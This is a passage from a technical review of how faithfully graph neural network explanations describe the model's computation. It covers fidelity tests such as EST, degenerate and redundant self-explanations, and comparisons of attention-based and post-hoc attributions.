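Light removal can also make a worthless explanation look almost perfectly sufficient. For the earlier model that accepts either the triangle or the lower sides, an explanation could consist of nodes 6, 7 and 8, which are in the tree and play no part in the prediction. The label would change only if the random removals damaged both the triangle and the lower sides, which happens in $(1-0.9^3)^2$, or about 7 percent, of samples. Plain Fid− would detect the problem, since the three tree nodes on their own give a probability of 0. The removal rate is a compromise, and users have to choose it without knowing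 how much redundant evidence the graph holds.

The other limit is that robust fidelity removes only edges. If a model counts coloured nodes, no amount of edge removal will affect it.

### The Extension Sufficiency Test

Azzolin and colleagues argue that every test restricted to one kind of change leaves room for unfaithful explanations designed around it. Their Extension Sufficiency Test (EST) considers all graphs that lie between the explanation and the full input and takes the worst case:

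$$\mathrm{EST}(R,G)=\max_{R\subseteq G'\subseteq G} d\bigl(f(G),f(G')\bigr),$$

where $d$ measures the difference between two predictions. For a self-explainable GNN, $f$ is the whole model, so the extractor runs again on every altered graph. A score of 0 means that nothing one removes outside the explanation affects the prediction.

If the house is the explanation, keeping or removing each of the other 15 edges gives 32,768 intermediate graphs, not counting those with nodes removed, so in practice the test samples a fixed number of them. For the edge counter, any sample with a missing edge is enough to reject the house. The three tree nodes that nearly passed robust fidelity fail this test because one of the intermediate graphs has no house in it.

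The example that motivated the test uses randomly connected graphs of red and blue nodes, each labelled with its majority colour. Every graph also contains one isolated green node and one isolated violet node, which carry no information about the label. A self-explainable GNN's extractor can still count the red and blue nodes, then select the green node if there are at least as many red nodes as blue, and the violet node otherwise. The classifier then predicts the label from the colour of the selected node. The model is perfectly accurate, but its explanation is always a node unrelated to the task.

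Take a graph with three red and two blue nodes. The model selects green and predicts "red".

- If only the green node remains, red and blue are tied at zero, the extractor selects green again, and the prediction survives. Fid− finds nothing wrong.
- Removing random edges does not change the counts, so RFid− finds nothing wrong either.
- Deleting the green node leaves the classifier without its signal, and the probability of "red" falls from 1 to 0.5. By Fid+, the green node looks important.
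- Deleting two red nodes puts blue in the majority and reverses the prediction, so EST rejects the explanation.

There are 32 ways to keep or drop the five coloured nodes, and six of them leave more blue nodes than red, so a random search would soon find one. With 20 red nodes and five blue ones, only about one choice in 2,200 leaves more blue than red, and 50 random draws would find one about 2 percent of the time.

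### A benchmark of known failures

To compare the tests, Azzolin and colleagues needed explanations that were certain to be unfaithful. They found some in normally trained models, but for the benchmark they produced them deliberately by adding a term to the training loss that rewards selecting designated irrelevant nodes. They did this for three architectures, GSAT, DIR and SMGNN. On the red and blue graphs, the manipulated models were at least 99 percent accurate and almost always selected the designated nodes.

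The other datasets were molecules, images of digits turned into graphs, and sentences with a comma and a full stop added to each. The designated nodes were background pixels in the digit graphs and punctuation in the sentences. Each test could try up to 50 altered graphs per explanation. A sufficiency test rejected an explanation if any of them changed the predicted label, and a necessity test rejected it if any left the label unchanged. The table gives the percentage of these bad explanations that each test rejected, as a range over the three architectures. The counterfactual fidelity test alters the model's raw importance scores both inside and outside the explanation.

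| Test | Red and blue | Molecules | Sentences | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the explanation (Fid−) | 12–32 | 21–70 | 8–51 | 65–93 |
| Delete the explanation (Fid+) | 15–27 | 4–5 | 9–44 | 38–58 |
| Swap in the rest of another graph | 0–3 | 99 | 7–14 | 99 |
| Remove random outside edges (RFid−) | 0–11 | 70–75 | 4–14 | 99 |
| Counterfactual fidelity | 5–50 | 55–69 | 23–42 | 91–95 |
| EST | 48–49 | 94–97 | 49–62 | 100 |

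On the red and blue graphs, swapping and robust fidelity accepted nearly all of the bad explanations, and EST rejected about half. RFid+ could not run on these graphs because a single isolated node has no edges to remove. With more samples, EST's rejection rate kept rising and reached about 65 percent, while the other tests either did not improve or levelled off around 17 percent.

Every explanation in this benchmark is bad, so a test that rejected everything would score 100. The near-perfect results for swapping on molecules and digits therefore don't show, on their own, that it can tell good explanations from bad ones. In a separate check on explanations that contained all the relevant information, swapping and counterfactual fidelity wrongly rejected some that EST accepted.

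EST can also reject faithful explanations, because its intermediate graphs may be as unlike the model's training data as those of any other deletion test. Taking the maximum makes this worse, because one unusual graph that changes the output is enough to cause a rejection. Azzolin and colleagues accept these false alarms. They argue that an auditor without access to the model or its data cannot tell whether the output changed because the graph was unusual or because the model relies on what was deleted, and that accepting a deceptive explanation does more harm than rejecting a faithful one.

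EST also fails to detect padding. If the explanation is the whole graph, there are no other graphs to try and the score is 0. GSAT, trained normally on the sentences, selected entire sentences, and EST rejected none of them. EST would also accept a wrong explanation in the running example. The classifier predicts "house" when the base's feature is below 50 and ignores the house completely. No part of the tree can push that feature above 44, so EST would accept the house as an explanation. EST only removes parts of the graph, while this model's reliance on the base shows up when something else replaces the tree.

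### Why matching the motif is a different test

Explanations can also be checked against the ground-truth motif in synthetic data, but a match is evidence of faithfulness only to the extent that we already know the model uses the motif. As earlier examples showed, a GNN may have learned another pattern. Faber and colleagues object to this comparison in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*. *Zorro* likens collecting the true explanation of a prediction to asking the trained model what it was thinking.

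Results on the original house dataset, where several explainers have been tested against the motif, give reason to doubt that. Himmelhuber and colleagues measured how uncertain their GNN was about a node's label when given only part of the graph. With four possible labels, complete uncertainty is an entropy of 1.39. For roof nodes, the entropy was 1.21 with the whole house and 1.25 with the roof node alone, so the rest of the house hardly reduced the uncertainty. For shoulder nodes, the entropy was slightly lower with the full neighbourhood (0.93) than with the house (0.96). The researchers recommend trying several candidate motifs on each trained model and treating the best one as the ground truth. The standard then depends on the model and is close to a sufficiency test.

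Motifs have also been used to validate faithfulness tests. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations based on Counterfactual and Factual Reasoning* (2022) scored explanations for necessity and sufficiency on three datasets with known motifs. The combined score ranked explainers in much the same order as accuracy against the motif did, and the paper concludes that one can trust the score where no motif is known. But if the model doesn't use the motif, a faithfulness test should give explanations that match the motif a low score, and this kind of validation would count that against the test. Azzolin and colleagues trained models to output explanations very close to the human-defined ones while relying on attributes that the explanations left out.

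*Measuring What Matters* uses a "pertinence" score that doesn't require motifs. It counts how often removing edges one at a time in the explainer's ranked order lowers the model's output faster than removing them in a random order. The random orders provide a chance level, which can also be added to the Jaccard score. Each removal lowers the edge counter's total by exactly 2 in any order, so no ranking can beat a random one and the pertinence is 0. This score is correct for any map that marks some edges as more important than others, because every edge contributes equally to this model's total.

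Another kind of test checks whether the explanation has found the real causes in the data. Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, train new GNNs to concentrate on the nodes an explainer picked out, and measure how much better they perform than an ordinary GNN on data that differs from the training set. They trained 11,200 models for this comparison. The score is useful to a chemist who wants to know which part of a molecule matters, but it can be low for a faithful explanation. Suppose a model has learned the shortcut from tree to "house" and is right a third of the time once the pairing is random. A faithful explanation highlights the tree, so a new model guided by it would do no better. An unfaithful explanation that highlights the house could produce a model that is always right, a 200 percent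 improvement.

### Why faithfulness tests disagree with one another

Tests that do examine the given model can still rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin and colleagues prove it with a small model that has four features and a score of 20 on the full input. Besides the two subtractions behind Fid− and Fid+, they use infidelity, which measures how badly a saliency map predicts the model's responses:

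$$\mathrm{INFD}=\mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^\top I-[s(x)-s(x-I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

Here $\phi$ holds the map's scores, $I$ is a change to the input $x$, and $s$ is the model's score. In the example, each change removes one feature and lowers the model's score by 12, 3, 2 or 1.

| Map's scores for features 1 to 4 | Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Loss if only the top two remain (low is good) | Loss without the top two (high is good) |
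|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different map scores best on each criterion. The first map perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but its top two features on their own score only 1 out of 20.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness tests measure different things, so it is a mistake to treat their disagreement as measurement error and look for the most accurate test. An explanation is faithful if it describes the model correctly, but a set of highlighted nodes can be read in more than one way. It could mean that the prediction depends on these nodes, or that these nodes are enough to support it. Similarly, a map's scores could be predictions about what happens when each feature changes, or just a ranking. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight existing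 criteria in a common form and show that they differ in which altered inputs are compared, what response counts in the explanation's favour, and how the results are combined.

Robust fidelity and EST differ in the last of these. Both keep the explanation and remove parts of the graph around it, but robust fidelity averages the results, while EST takes the worst one. That is why the three irrelevant tree nodes nearly passed robust fidelity but failed EST.

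On this view, the choice of test depends on what someone will use the explanation for. Shanklin and colleagues use the example of the notices that American lenders must send to people they turn down. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone, while late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A method that splits joint effects evenly gives the first two factors 2 each, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. But correcting either credit history or credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. If the record of credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would put the right factors on this notice. That ranking fails when either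 of two problems is enough to trigger the full penalty, because correcting only one doesn't change the score. The model that accepts either the triangle or the lower sides of a house has this either-or structure.

The argument covers tests that compare a fixed model's outputs on different inputs. Shanklin and colleagues mention another definition, under which an explanation is faithful if the model's internal computation runs through it. For self-explainable GNNs, an explanation can meet one definition and fail the other. When a model counts red and blue nodes and selects the green one, its classifier computes the label from the green node. The explanation therefore correctly identifies what the classifier used, but not why this graph got the label "red".

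## When a model's own explanation does not describe its computation

In 2023, Christiansen and colleagues gave an early reason to doubt that self-explainable GNNs are faithful by design, by comparing the models' explanations with random subgraphs. They tested GISST, which selects edges and features under a size penalty, and two architectures that compare the graph with learned prototypes, ProtGNN and PIGNN (in two versions). Excluding two cases in which ProtGNN failed to learn the task, the random subgraphs were at least as sufficient as the model's explanations in three of 14 combinations of model and dataset, and at least as necessary in seven.

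One version of PIGNN classified every Ba2Motif graph correctly, but deleting its explanation changed the classification for only 1 percent of graphs, while deleting a random subgraph changed it for half. On a set of molecules, ProtGNN's explanations and random subgraphs both got a perfect score on a measure of how much the predicted probabilities change when the model receives only the explanation. Christiansen and colleagues write that the models were better at producing necessary explanations than sufficient ones. Their results suggest the opposite, because the scores for sufficiency (Fid−) were generally much closer to their ideal value than the scores for necessity (Fid+).

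A prototype model's explanation may be faithful as a statement about prototypes but no longer faithful once someone converts it into nodes and edges. A model that passes selected nodes straight to a classifier doesn't need this conversion, but it can fail in another way.

### How an irrelevant node can encode the label

A degenerate explanation encodes the predicted label but doesn't show what the model inferred the label from. Azzolin and colleagues prove that such explanations can be optimal under the losses used to train GSAT, SMGNN and three similar models. (SMGNN is a self-explainable GNN that pays a penalty proportional to the total score it gives the nodes.)

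The theorem assumes that each graph $G$ has one correct label $\phi(G)$, and that every graph contains the same set of marker nodes, one for each label. Because the marker nodes are always present, they carry no information about the label. The extractor must also be hard, meaning that it gives each node either a score of 1 or the lowest available score, which is 0 for SMGNN and the baseline $r$ for GSAT. Finally, at least one node must score 1. If $z_y$ is the marker node for label $y$, the following model then achieves the lowest possible loss:

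$$e(G)=z_{\phi(G)},\qquad g(z_y)=y.$$

The extractor predicts the label from the whole graph and selects the matching marker node. The classifier then converts that node back into the label.

The proof shows that no model can have a lower loss than this one. The model always predicts correctly, so its loss consists only of the penalty on the explanation. For GSAT, the penalty is zero for a node with score $r$ and $\ln(1/r)$ for a node with score 1. At least one node must score 1, so the total penalty is at least $\ln(1/r)$, and this model's penalty is exactly that. The argument for SMGNN is the same, except that the penalty for a selected node is a fixed amount divided by the size of the graph.

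Suppose that, in the running example, the tree's root (node 6) and one of its leaves (node 20) had distinctive features. Both nodes are present whether the graph contains a house or a ring. A GSAT model that scores nodes, with $r=0.7$, could select the root for "house" and the leaf for "ring", which would add 0.36 to the training loss. Selecting the five nodes of the house would add 1.78. The loss is therefore lower when the model selects an irrelevant node than when it selects the correct explanation. In a second theorem, Azzolin and colleagues extend this to irrelevant subgraphs, showing that selecting one no larger than the true motif gives a loss at least as low as selecting the motif.

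Both theorems show that degenerate solutions exist, but not that training will find them. An optimal model can also swap its marker nodes, so that the root encodes "ring" and the leaf encodes "house", without changing the accuracy or the penalty. Two equally good models can therefore give opposite explanations for the same graph.

### The red, blue, green and violet graphs

The coloured graphs from the previous section are an example, with the isolated green and violet nodes as markers. If label 1 stands for a blue majority and label 0 for anything else, the two parts of the model are

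$$e(G)=\begin{cases}\text{green node}&\text{if } n_{\text{red}}\ge n_{\text{blue}}\\ \text{violet node}&\text{if } n_{\text{blue}}>n_{\text{red}}\end{cases}\qquad
g(R)=\begin{cases}0&\text{if } R \text{ is the green node}\\ 1&\text{if } R \text{ is the violet node}\\ 0.5&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Recolouring one red node blue in the graph with three red and two blue nodes makes the extractor select the violet node instead of the green one. The output changes from 0 to 1, although the green and violet nodes are unchanged. A user who trusted the explanations would conclude that green nodes indicate one class and violet nodes the other, and would not learn that the model counts red and blue nodes.

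A very simple classifier can do its part of this. Let $u$ be 1 if the green node is selected and 0 otherwise, and define $v$ the same way for the violet node. The classifier $\sigma(10(v-u))$ outputs 0.00005 when only the green node is selected, 0.99995 when only the violet node is selected, and 0.5 when neither is.

The extractor needs more than ordinary message passing, because no path connects the green node to the red and blue ones. Its score for the green node could not depend on their counts, however many rounds it ran. The GNNs that Azzolin and colleagues trained also add a sum over the whole graph to each node's update, which gives the isolated nodes access to the counts.

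### What models select after ordinary training

Degenerate explanations can appear even when nobody induces them deliberately. Azzolin and colleagues trained GSAT, DIR and SMGNN with their usual losses and chose settings that favoured small explanations. The table gives the accuracy, the percentage of explanations that EST and Fid− rejected, and what the model selected in one representative training run. It omits DIR on the digits and the molecules, where its accuracy was only 20 and 54 percent respectively.

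| Data | Model | Accuracy | EST | Fid− | Selected nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured graphs | GSAT | 100 | 59 | 12 | one red node for label 0, one blue for label 1 |
| Coloured graphs | DIR | 98 | 70 | 28 | the violet node for label 0, usually one blue for label 1 |
| Coloured graphs | SMGNN | 99 | 87 | 54 | green and violet for label 0, nothing for label 1 |
| Digits | GSAT | 95 | 2 | 1 | the digit and some background |
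| Digits | SMGNN | 87 | 99.5 | 69 | background |
| Molecules | GSAT | 81 | 65 | 51 | single atoms that say little about the label |
| Molecules | SMGNN | 78 | 75 | 62 | single atoms that say little about the label |
| Sentences | GSAT | 84 | 0 | 0 | the whole sentence |
| Sentences | DIR | 83 | 50 | 38 | punctuation and words such as "and" and "by" |
| Sentences | SMGNN | 83 | 4 | 2 | emotional words |

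The contrast is clearest on the digit images because the correct explanation is known. GSAT's scores matched the digit with an AUROC of 0.83. SMGNN's AUROC was 0.43, slightly worse than chance, although it still classified 87 percent of the images correctly. Background patches alone don't show which digit is in the image, so SMGNN's extractor must have used the digit and encoded the result in which background patches it selected.

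This doesn't mean GSAT is the safer architecture. For this experiment, Azzolin and colleagues raised SMGNN's size penalty on the digits from 0.01 to 1 but left GSAT's settings unchanged. They also reduced the share of the graph that DIR selects from 50 to 1 percent on the coloured graphs and from 60 to 10 percent on the sentences. The selections of green and violet nodes, background and punctuation came from models with these stricter settings. With its original settings, SMGNN selected sensible words on the sentences.

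A strict limit on the size of an explanation can prevent a model from being accurate while faithfully explaining its predictions. One percent of a coloured graph is about one node, and no single node shows which colour is in the majority. If DIR is right 98 percent of the time, its choice of node must encode the count. The theorem doesn't cover DIR, so the problem isn't limited to losses with a particular penalty.

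SMGNN's behaviour on the coloured graphs also departs from the theorem's assumption that at least one node is selected. In the run shown, it selected no nodes for label 1. An empty selection incurs an even smaller penalty than a marker node, and a classifier can distinguish it from a non-empty selection.

High rejection rates can occur even when the label isn't hidden in the selection. On the molecules, GSAT gave most atoms scores of about 0.85, but Azzolin and colleagues counted only atoms above 0.9 as selected. The classifier therefore received the other atoms at nearly full weight. The selected atoms were insufficient, as EST reported, but this may be largely because of the threshold.

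### Minimal explanations that omit other causes

Even a model that doesn't use marker nodes can select too little of the graph. In *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) define a trivial explanation as a smallest part $R$ of the graph $G$ for which the model gives the same label as for the whole graph, so that $f(R)=f(G)$. They prove that the losses of GSAT, SMGNN and similar models are lowest for exactly these explanations. The theorem assumes a hard extractor, a model that is always right, and a classifier that would label any graph correctly on its own. The prediction error is then zero whatever the size of the explanation, so the loss is lowest when the explanation is as small as possible.

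On the coloured graphs, a single red, green or violet node has no blue majority, so any of them is a trivial explanation for label 0. For label 1, the smallest sufficient part is one blue node. GSAT selected almost exactly this in the run in the table. A red or blue node looks more reasonable than a green or violet one, but it still doesn't show that the model compares two counts. This theorem doesn't cover the model that uses the violet node for label 1, because a classifier that was correct on its own would give a lone violet node the label 0.

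Trivial explanations can also be the same for models that work differently. Suppose one model answers "yes" if the graph has at least one edge, and another answers "yes" if no node is isolated. Any single edge is a trivial explanation for either model when both answer "yes", and any single node is one when both answer "no". In a graph with three nodes, only two of which are connected, the second model answers "no" because of the isolated node, but either connected node, taken alone, is an equally valid trivial explanation.

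A further theorem shows that a trivial explanation can score zero on a faithfulness measure that requires both sufficiency and necessity. If a graph has several edges, the first model's explanation is just one of them. Deleting that edge leaves the answer at "yes", so the explanation's necessity is zero, and the combined score, a harmonic mean, is zero too. The earlier model that accepts either the triangle or the lower sides of a house has the same problem, because a trivial explanation would select only one of the two parts.

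This kind of explanation is well suited to tasks that depend on finding a motif. If a model outputs "yes" whenever the graph contains a certain pattern, the smallest copy of that pattern guarantees the output whatever else remains in the graph. Azzolin and colleagues (2025) therefore defend selection models for such tasks. For other tasks, explanations with the same guarantee can be too large to be useful. In the running example, an explanation would need at least 12 of the 21 edges to guarantee that no node is isolated.

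### Selections that include too much

Weak size penalties cause the opposite failure, a redundant explanation that contains the evidence along with parts the prediction doesn't need, as when GSAT selected whole sentences. *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* (Tai, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) identifies redundancy as the reason that models trained with different random seeds give different explanations. Researchers often choose the strength of the penalty by accuracy on held-out data, which can favour a weak penalty because extra nodes don't necessarily reduce accuracy.

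Suppose two models use the house in the running example. One selects it together with nodes 6, 7 and 8, and the other selects it with nodes 18, 19 and 20. Their explanations share five of the eleven nodes selected in total, a Jaccard score of 0.45, even though both models rely on the same evidence.

Tai and colleagues found redundancy hard to eliminate, but they could reduce it by combining the explanations of several trained models. In the example, both models select the house, so averaging would give each house node a score of 1 and each of the six tree nodes a score of 0.5. This works if the models use the same evidence. If one model used node 6, however, averaging would understate that node's importance to the model. A combined explanation can therefore be more plausible but less faithful to any one model.

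### Explanations that change on a second pass

Some edge scores change when a self-explainable GNN receives its own explanation as input. Tai and colleagues call this self-inconsistency and observed it in four models of different designs, GAT, CAL, SMGNN and GSAT. The immediate cause is that the explanation's reduced edge weights alter the messages the extractor uses to compute its scores.

This doesn't explain why edges in the known motif mostly keep their scores while some others don't. Tai and colleagues propose that training gives some edges a stable signal to be selected and others a stable signal to be ignored, while the scores of the rest depend on their surroundings. To test this, they varied the size penalty of SMGNN on Ba2Motif and measured how closely changes in an edge's score followed changes in its neighbours' scores. With a weak penalty, the scores of motif edges depended little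 on their neighbours. The dependence grew as the penalty rose, and at the strongest setting it could exceed that of the other edges. Accuracy fell from 95–97 percent to 81 percent. The results fit the hypothesis, but Tai and colleagues inferred the signals from the scores and didn't identify them inside the network.

Their correction, called Self-Denoising, lowers the score of each edge that changes. If an edge scores $m$ the first time and $m'$ the second, its new score is

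$$\tilde m=\max\bigl(0,\ (1-\eta\,|m-m'|)\,m\bigr),$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose a house edge scores 0.80 and then 0.78, while a tree edge scores 0.85 and then 0.35. With $\eta=1$, their corrected scores are 0.78 and 0.43, so the house edge now ranks higher.

The correction needs one extra pass through the model and adds about 4 to 6 percent more computation, whereas combining five models adds about 400 percent. It improved the match with the known motif in all 16 combinations of four models and four datasets, by up to 3.9 percentage points of AUROC. Its effect on faithfulness was mixed. Fid− for GAT improved from 2.1 to 1.2 percent on molecules with benzene rings but worsened from 0.4 to 1.2 percent on the mutagenicity data. Tai and colleagues attribute the mixed results partly to the unfamiliar edge weights that the correction creates.

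Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, train models to be self-consistent, on the grounds that faithfulness and self-consistency are closely tied. If an explanation preserves the evidence behind a prediction, the model should select it again when given only that explanation. But a model can also select an explanation again when it doesn't preserve that evidence, as the coloured graphs show. With a red majority, the extractor selects the green node again when it receives only that node, which is also why Fid− found nothing wrong. The explanation is self-consistent but irrelevant to how the model inferred the label. With a blue majority, the extractor receives only the violet node, and its rule would now select a green node, which is no longer there. The second pass therefore exposes the problem only for the blue-majority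 label.

### Designs that avoid hiding the evidence

Text researchers encountered degenerate explanations before graph researchers did, and Azzolin and colleagues review the remedies proposed for text. One is to train an opponent to predict the label from everything outside the explanation, which pushes the extractor to include all the evidence. This can make explanations larger and more redundant, and DIR, which uses a similar idea, still selected violet nodes and punctuation. Another remedy is to use the same network for the extractor and the classifier. GSAT does this, but its explanations still selected a single red or blue node, which did not reveal the count.

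Dual-channel GNNs, which the 2025 paper by Azzolin and colleagues introduced, address tasks that a subgraph explains badly. They combine a self-explainable GNN with a simple model that looks only at the sum of the node features:

$$f_2(G)=\sigma\Bigl(W\sum_{v\in G}x_v\Bigr).$$

If $W$ gives blue nodes a weight of 1 and red nodes a weight of −1, this channel compares the two counts directly, and anyone can read the rule from the weights. A small network then combines the two channels and learns how much to use each.

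Azzolin and colleagues checked what each channel contributes by switching off one at a time. The table shows the accuracy of the version built on GSAT.

| Task | Both channels | Without the graph channel | Without the rule channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| More red or more blue nodes | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| A cycle and at least two red nodes | 100 | 50 | 60 |
| Which motif the graph contains | 93 | 34 | 93 |

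The model used the rule for counting, the graph channel for motifs, and both when the task needed both. Learning the rule also helped on some unfamiliar graphs. In one test with red and blue nodes, plain SMGNN was right 85 percent of the time and its dual-channel version 100 percent. But on one set of unfamiliar motif graphs, accuracy fell from 62 to 43 percent.

The second channel gives the model one less reason to encode a count in a subgraph, but it doesn't prevent degenerate explanations of motifs. In the running example with a marked root and leaf, both marks appear in every graph, so the feature sum doesn't reveal that the model is using them as a code. The graph channel could still detect the house and select the root.

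Additive models have no extractor that could choose such a code. *Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions* (2026) proposes them in response to evidence that models with extractors or prototypes can be unfaithful. If an additive model attributes each contribution to the node whose feature produced it, the green and violet nodes add the same amount to the prediction for every coloured graph, so any difference between the predictions must appear in the contributions of the red and blue nodes.

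## What experiments comparing built-in and post-hoc explanations have found

The most direct experiment would measure the overlap between the group of nodes a trained GNN selects and the nodes a post-hoc explainer highlights for the same GNN, then report it beside the overlap expected by chance. A limited literature search found no study that does this. The closest studies apply both kinds of explanation to one GNN but score each against something else, such as a known motif or the measured effect of an edge. Most other comparisons run the explainer on a different GNN from the one that supplied the built-in explanation.

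### Two explanations of one network

*Towards Automated Evaluation of Explanations in Graph Neural Networks* (2021) proposed that a large overlap between an explainer's subgraph and a clustering of the graph should increase confidence in the explanation. But separate algorithms would produce the clusters, so a large overlap would show that the explanation follows the structure of the graph, which it could do whether or not the model used that structure. The self-consistency test from Tai and colleagues compares two explanations of one network by the average difference between their edge scores, but the network produces both explanations itself.

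Proszewska and Siddharth come closest to a direct comparison. Their evaluation framework, AIM, includes tests in which several explanation methods run on the same trained network. For a graph attention network (GAT), one of the methods uses the model's own attention weights. For kernel and prototype networks, they introduce SHAPExplainer. It first estimates how much each learned pattern $i$ contributed to the output, using SHAP values $\phi_i$, and then divides that contribution among the nodes. In a kernel network, node $j$'s score is

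$$w_j=\sum_i \phi_i\,\frac{S_{ji}}{\sum_k S_{ki}},$$

where $S_{ji}$ is the similarity between pattern $i$ and the neighbourhood of node $j$. If one pattern contributed 2 and another −0.5, a node that supplied 30 percent of the first similarity and 10 percent of the second would score 0.55. The method is partly intrinsic, because the similarities come from the model's computation, and partly post-hoc, because the SHAP values are estimates made afterwards.

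Proszewska and Siddharth scored every map by its Jaccard overlap with the known motif. They did not compare the maps with each other, but their scores put limits on how much the maps can overlap. If $S$ and $T$ are the two explanations and $M$ is the motif, the triangle inequality gives an upper limit as well as the lower one described earlier:

$$J(S,T)\ \le\ 1-\lvert J(S,M)-J(T,M)\rvert .$$

The limits also hold for average scores, as long as both averages cover the same networks and graphs. In the table, these limits are applied to Ba2Motif and to MUTAG, a small set of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations. KerGNN and GKNN are kernel networks, and ProtGNN is a prototype network. The post-hoc method is GNNExplainer except for GKNN, where it is Shapley value sampling, a method related to SHAP.

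| Network and its own map | Ba2Motif: own map, post-hoc | Possible overlap | MUTAG: own map, post-hoc | Possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT, attention | 0.20, 0.20 | 0–1.00 | 0.75, 0.73 | 0.48–0.98 |
| ProtGNN, SHAPExplainer | 0.33, 0.18 | 0–0.85 | 0.64, 0.76 | 0.40–0.88 |
| KerGNN, SHAPExplainer | 0.33, 0.26 | 0–0.93 | 0.76, 0.78 | 0.54–0.98 |
| GKNN, SHAPExplainer | 0.49, 0.20 | 0–0.71 | 0.79, 0.54 | 0.33–0.75 |

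On Ba2Motif the limits are too wide to be useful. On MUTAG they guarantee an average overlap of at least about a half for the GAT and KerGNN, but this may not reflect real agreement. Proszewska and Siddharth chose the cutoff for each map that best matched the motif, which pushes both maps towards the same nodes. Two maps that each cover most of a molecule would also overlap heavily, whatever the model had used.

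On Ba2Motif, the GAT's attention and GNNExplainer both scored 0.20. Each graph has 25 nodes, five of them in the motif, so an explanation that highlights the whole graph also scores exactly 0.20. Both methods may therefore have done no better than highlighting everything, even with the most favourable cutoff. Their equal scores are not evidence that they found the same nodes.

Proszewska and Siddharth also altered the patterns that the kernel and prototype networks had learned, recomputed the explanations, and found that they often changed little. The two researchers suggest that the networks may not be using the learned patterns as intended, which would be a problem for any explanation based on resemblance to those patterns.

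### Attention weights and measured effects

Attention weights come from the model's own computation, but an edge has several of them, one for each layer. The usual practice is to average them. Shin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*, argue that this average misrepresents how messages reach the node that the model is labelling. Their alternative, GATT, follows every path $p$ that starts with edge $e$ and ends at that node, and multiplies the attention weights $\alpha$ along it:

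$$\phi_e=\sum_{p}\ \alpha(e)\prod_{e'\text{ after }e\text{ in }p}\alpha(e').$$

GATT weights each step of a message's path by the attention in the layer where that step happens. Suppose a two-layer GAT labels the roof of the house. The edge from a shoulder to the roof has attention 0.9 in the first layer and 0.25 in the second, and so does the edge from a bottom corner to that shoulder. Both edges average 0.575. But the shoulder's message can reach the roof in the second layer, or reach it in the first and stay there. If the roof gives its own previous state a weight of 0.25, the shoulder's edge scores $0.25+0.9\times0.25=0.475$. The corner's message has to pass through the shoulder, so its edge scores only $0.9\times0.25=0.225$. An edge's GATT score therefore depends on which node the model is labelling, which resolves the earlier objection that its attention does not.

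To test the scores, Shin and colleagues picked 100 nodes in each of seven real datasets. For every edge that could affect a node's label, they set the edge's raw attention score to zero before the step that turns scores into weights, then measured how the output changed. They did this for GAT and a later version, GATv2, with two and three layers. The table gives the range of results over all datasets and both depths.

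| Measure | GAT: GATT | GAT: average attention | GATv2: GATT | GATv2: average attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the drop in confidence | 0.69 to 0.88 | 0.05 to 0.37 | 0.03 to 0.27 | −0.06 to 0.06 |
| AUROC for predicting a changed label | 0.87 to 1.00 | 0.68 to 0.92 | 0.64 to 1.00 | 0.26 to 0.97 |

For GAT, this is good evidence that GATT tracks what the network used. The correlations for GATv2 are too weak to support Shin and colleagues' conclusion that attention-based GNNs are highly explainable in general. GATv2's AUROCs look better, but random scores, which should have an AUROC close to 0.5, ranged from 0.13 to 0.76. Perhaps so few edges changed the label that the measure was very noisy.

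The test changes attention and then checks a score computed from attention, so some correlation is to be expected. Also, setting an edge's raw score to zero doesn't remove the edge. If four incoming messages all have raw scores of zero, each already gets a weight of 0.25, so setting one of the scores to zero changes nothing. An edge whose raw score was negative would gain weight. This could explain some of the weak results for GATv2.

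Shin and colleagues then ran seven post-hoc methods on the same trained networks and scored all the maps against known answers. They used the original house data and a dataset called Infection, where the answer is the path from an infected node to the node in question. The table shows some of the AUROCs for three-layer networks.

| Network and data | GATT | Average attention | GNNExplainer | Integrated gradients |
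|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT, houses | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| GAT, Infection | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| GATv2, houses | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| GATv2, Infection | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

In the last row, the two ways of reading the same attention weights differ by 0.39, while GATT and GNNExplainer differ by only 0.10. The overlap between a GAT's "own" explanation and a post-hoc map could therefore depend heavily on the method used to convert attention into edge scores. GATT's maps are also biased on the house data, where they tend to favour the edges closest to the labelled node, even within the house.

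### Explainers applied to a different network

A built-in and a post-hoc explanation can differ without either being wrong if they come from different networks. One network may recognise a house from its triangle and another from the three lower sides of its square. A built-in explanation of the first and a post-hoc explanation of the second could then have no edge in common, even if both were perfectly faithful. Such a comparison covers the whole pipeline behind each explanation, including the architecture, the training run and the explanation method.

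Readers can easily lose track of which network an explanation belongs to. *Beyond Anatomy* (2026) uses GNNs to classify autism from graphs of brain regions and explains them with gradient saliency and GNNExplainer. Its best classifier, an ensemble of GATs, was 95 percent accurate. But its summary of the important regions is labeled as a GCN's, and the study's two GCN configurations were only 73 and 84 percent accurate. The paper rightly does not treat these importance scores as a validation of the ensemble.

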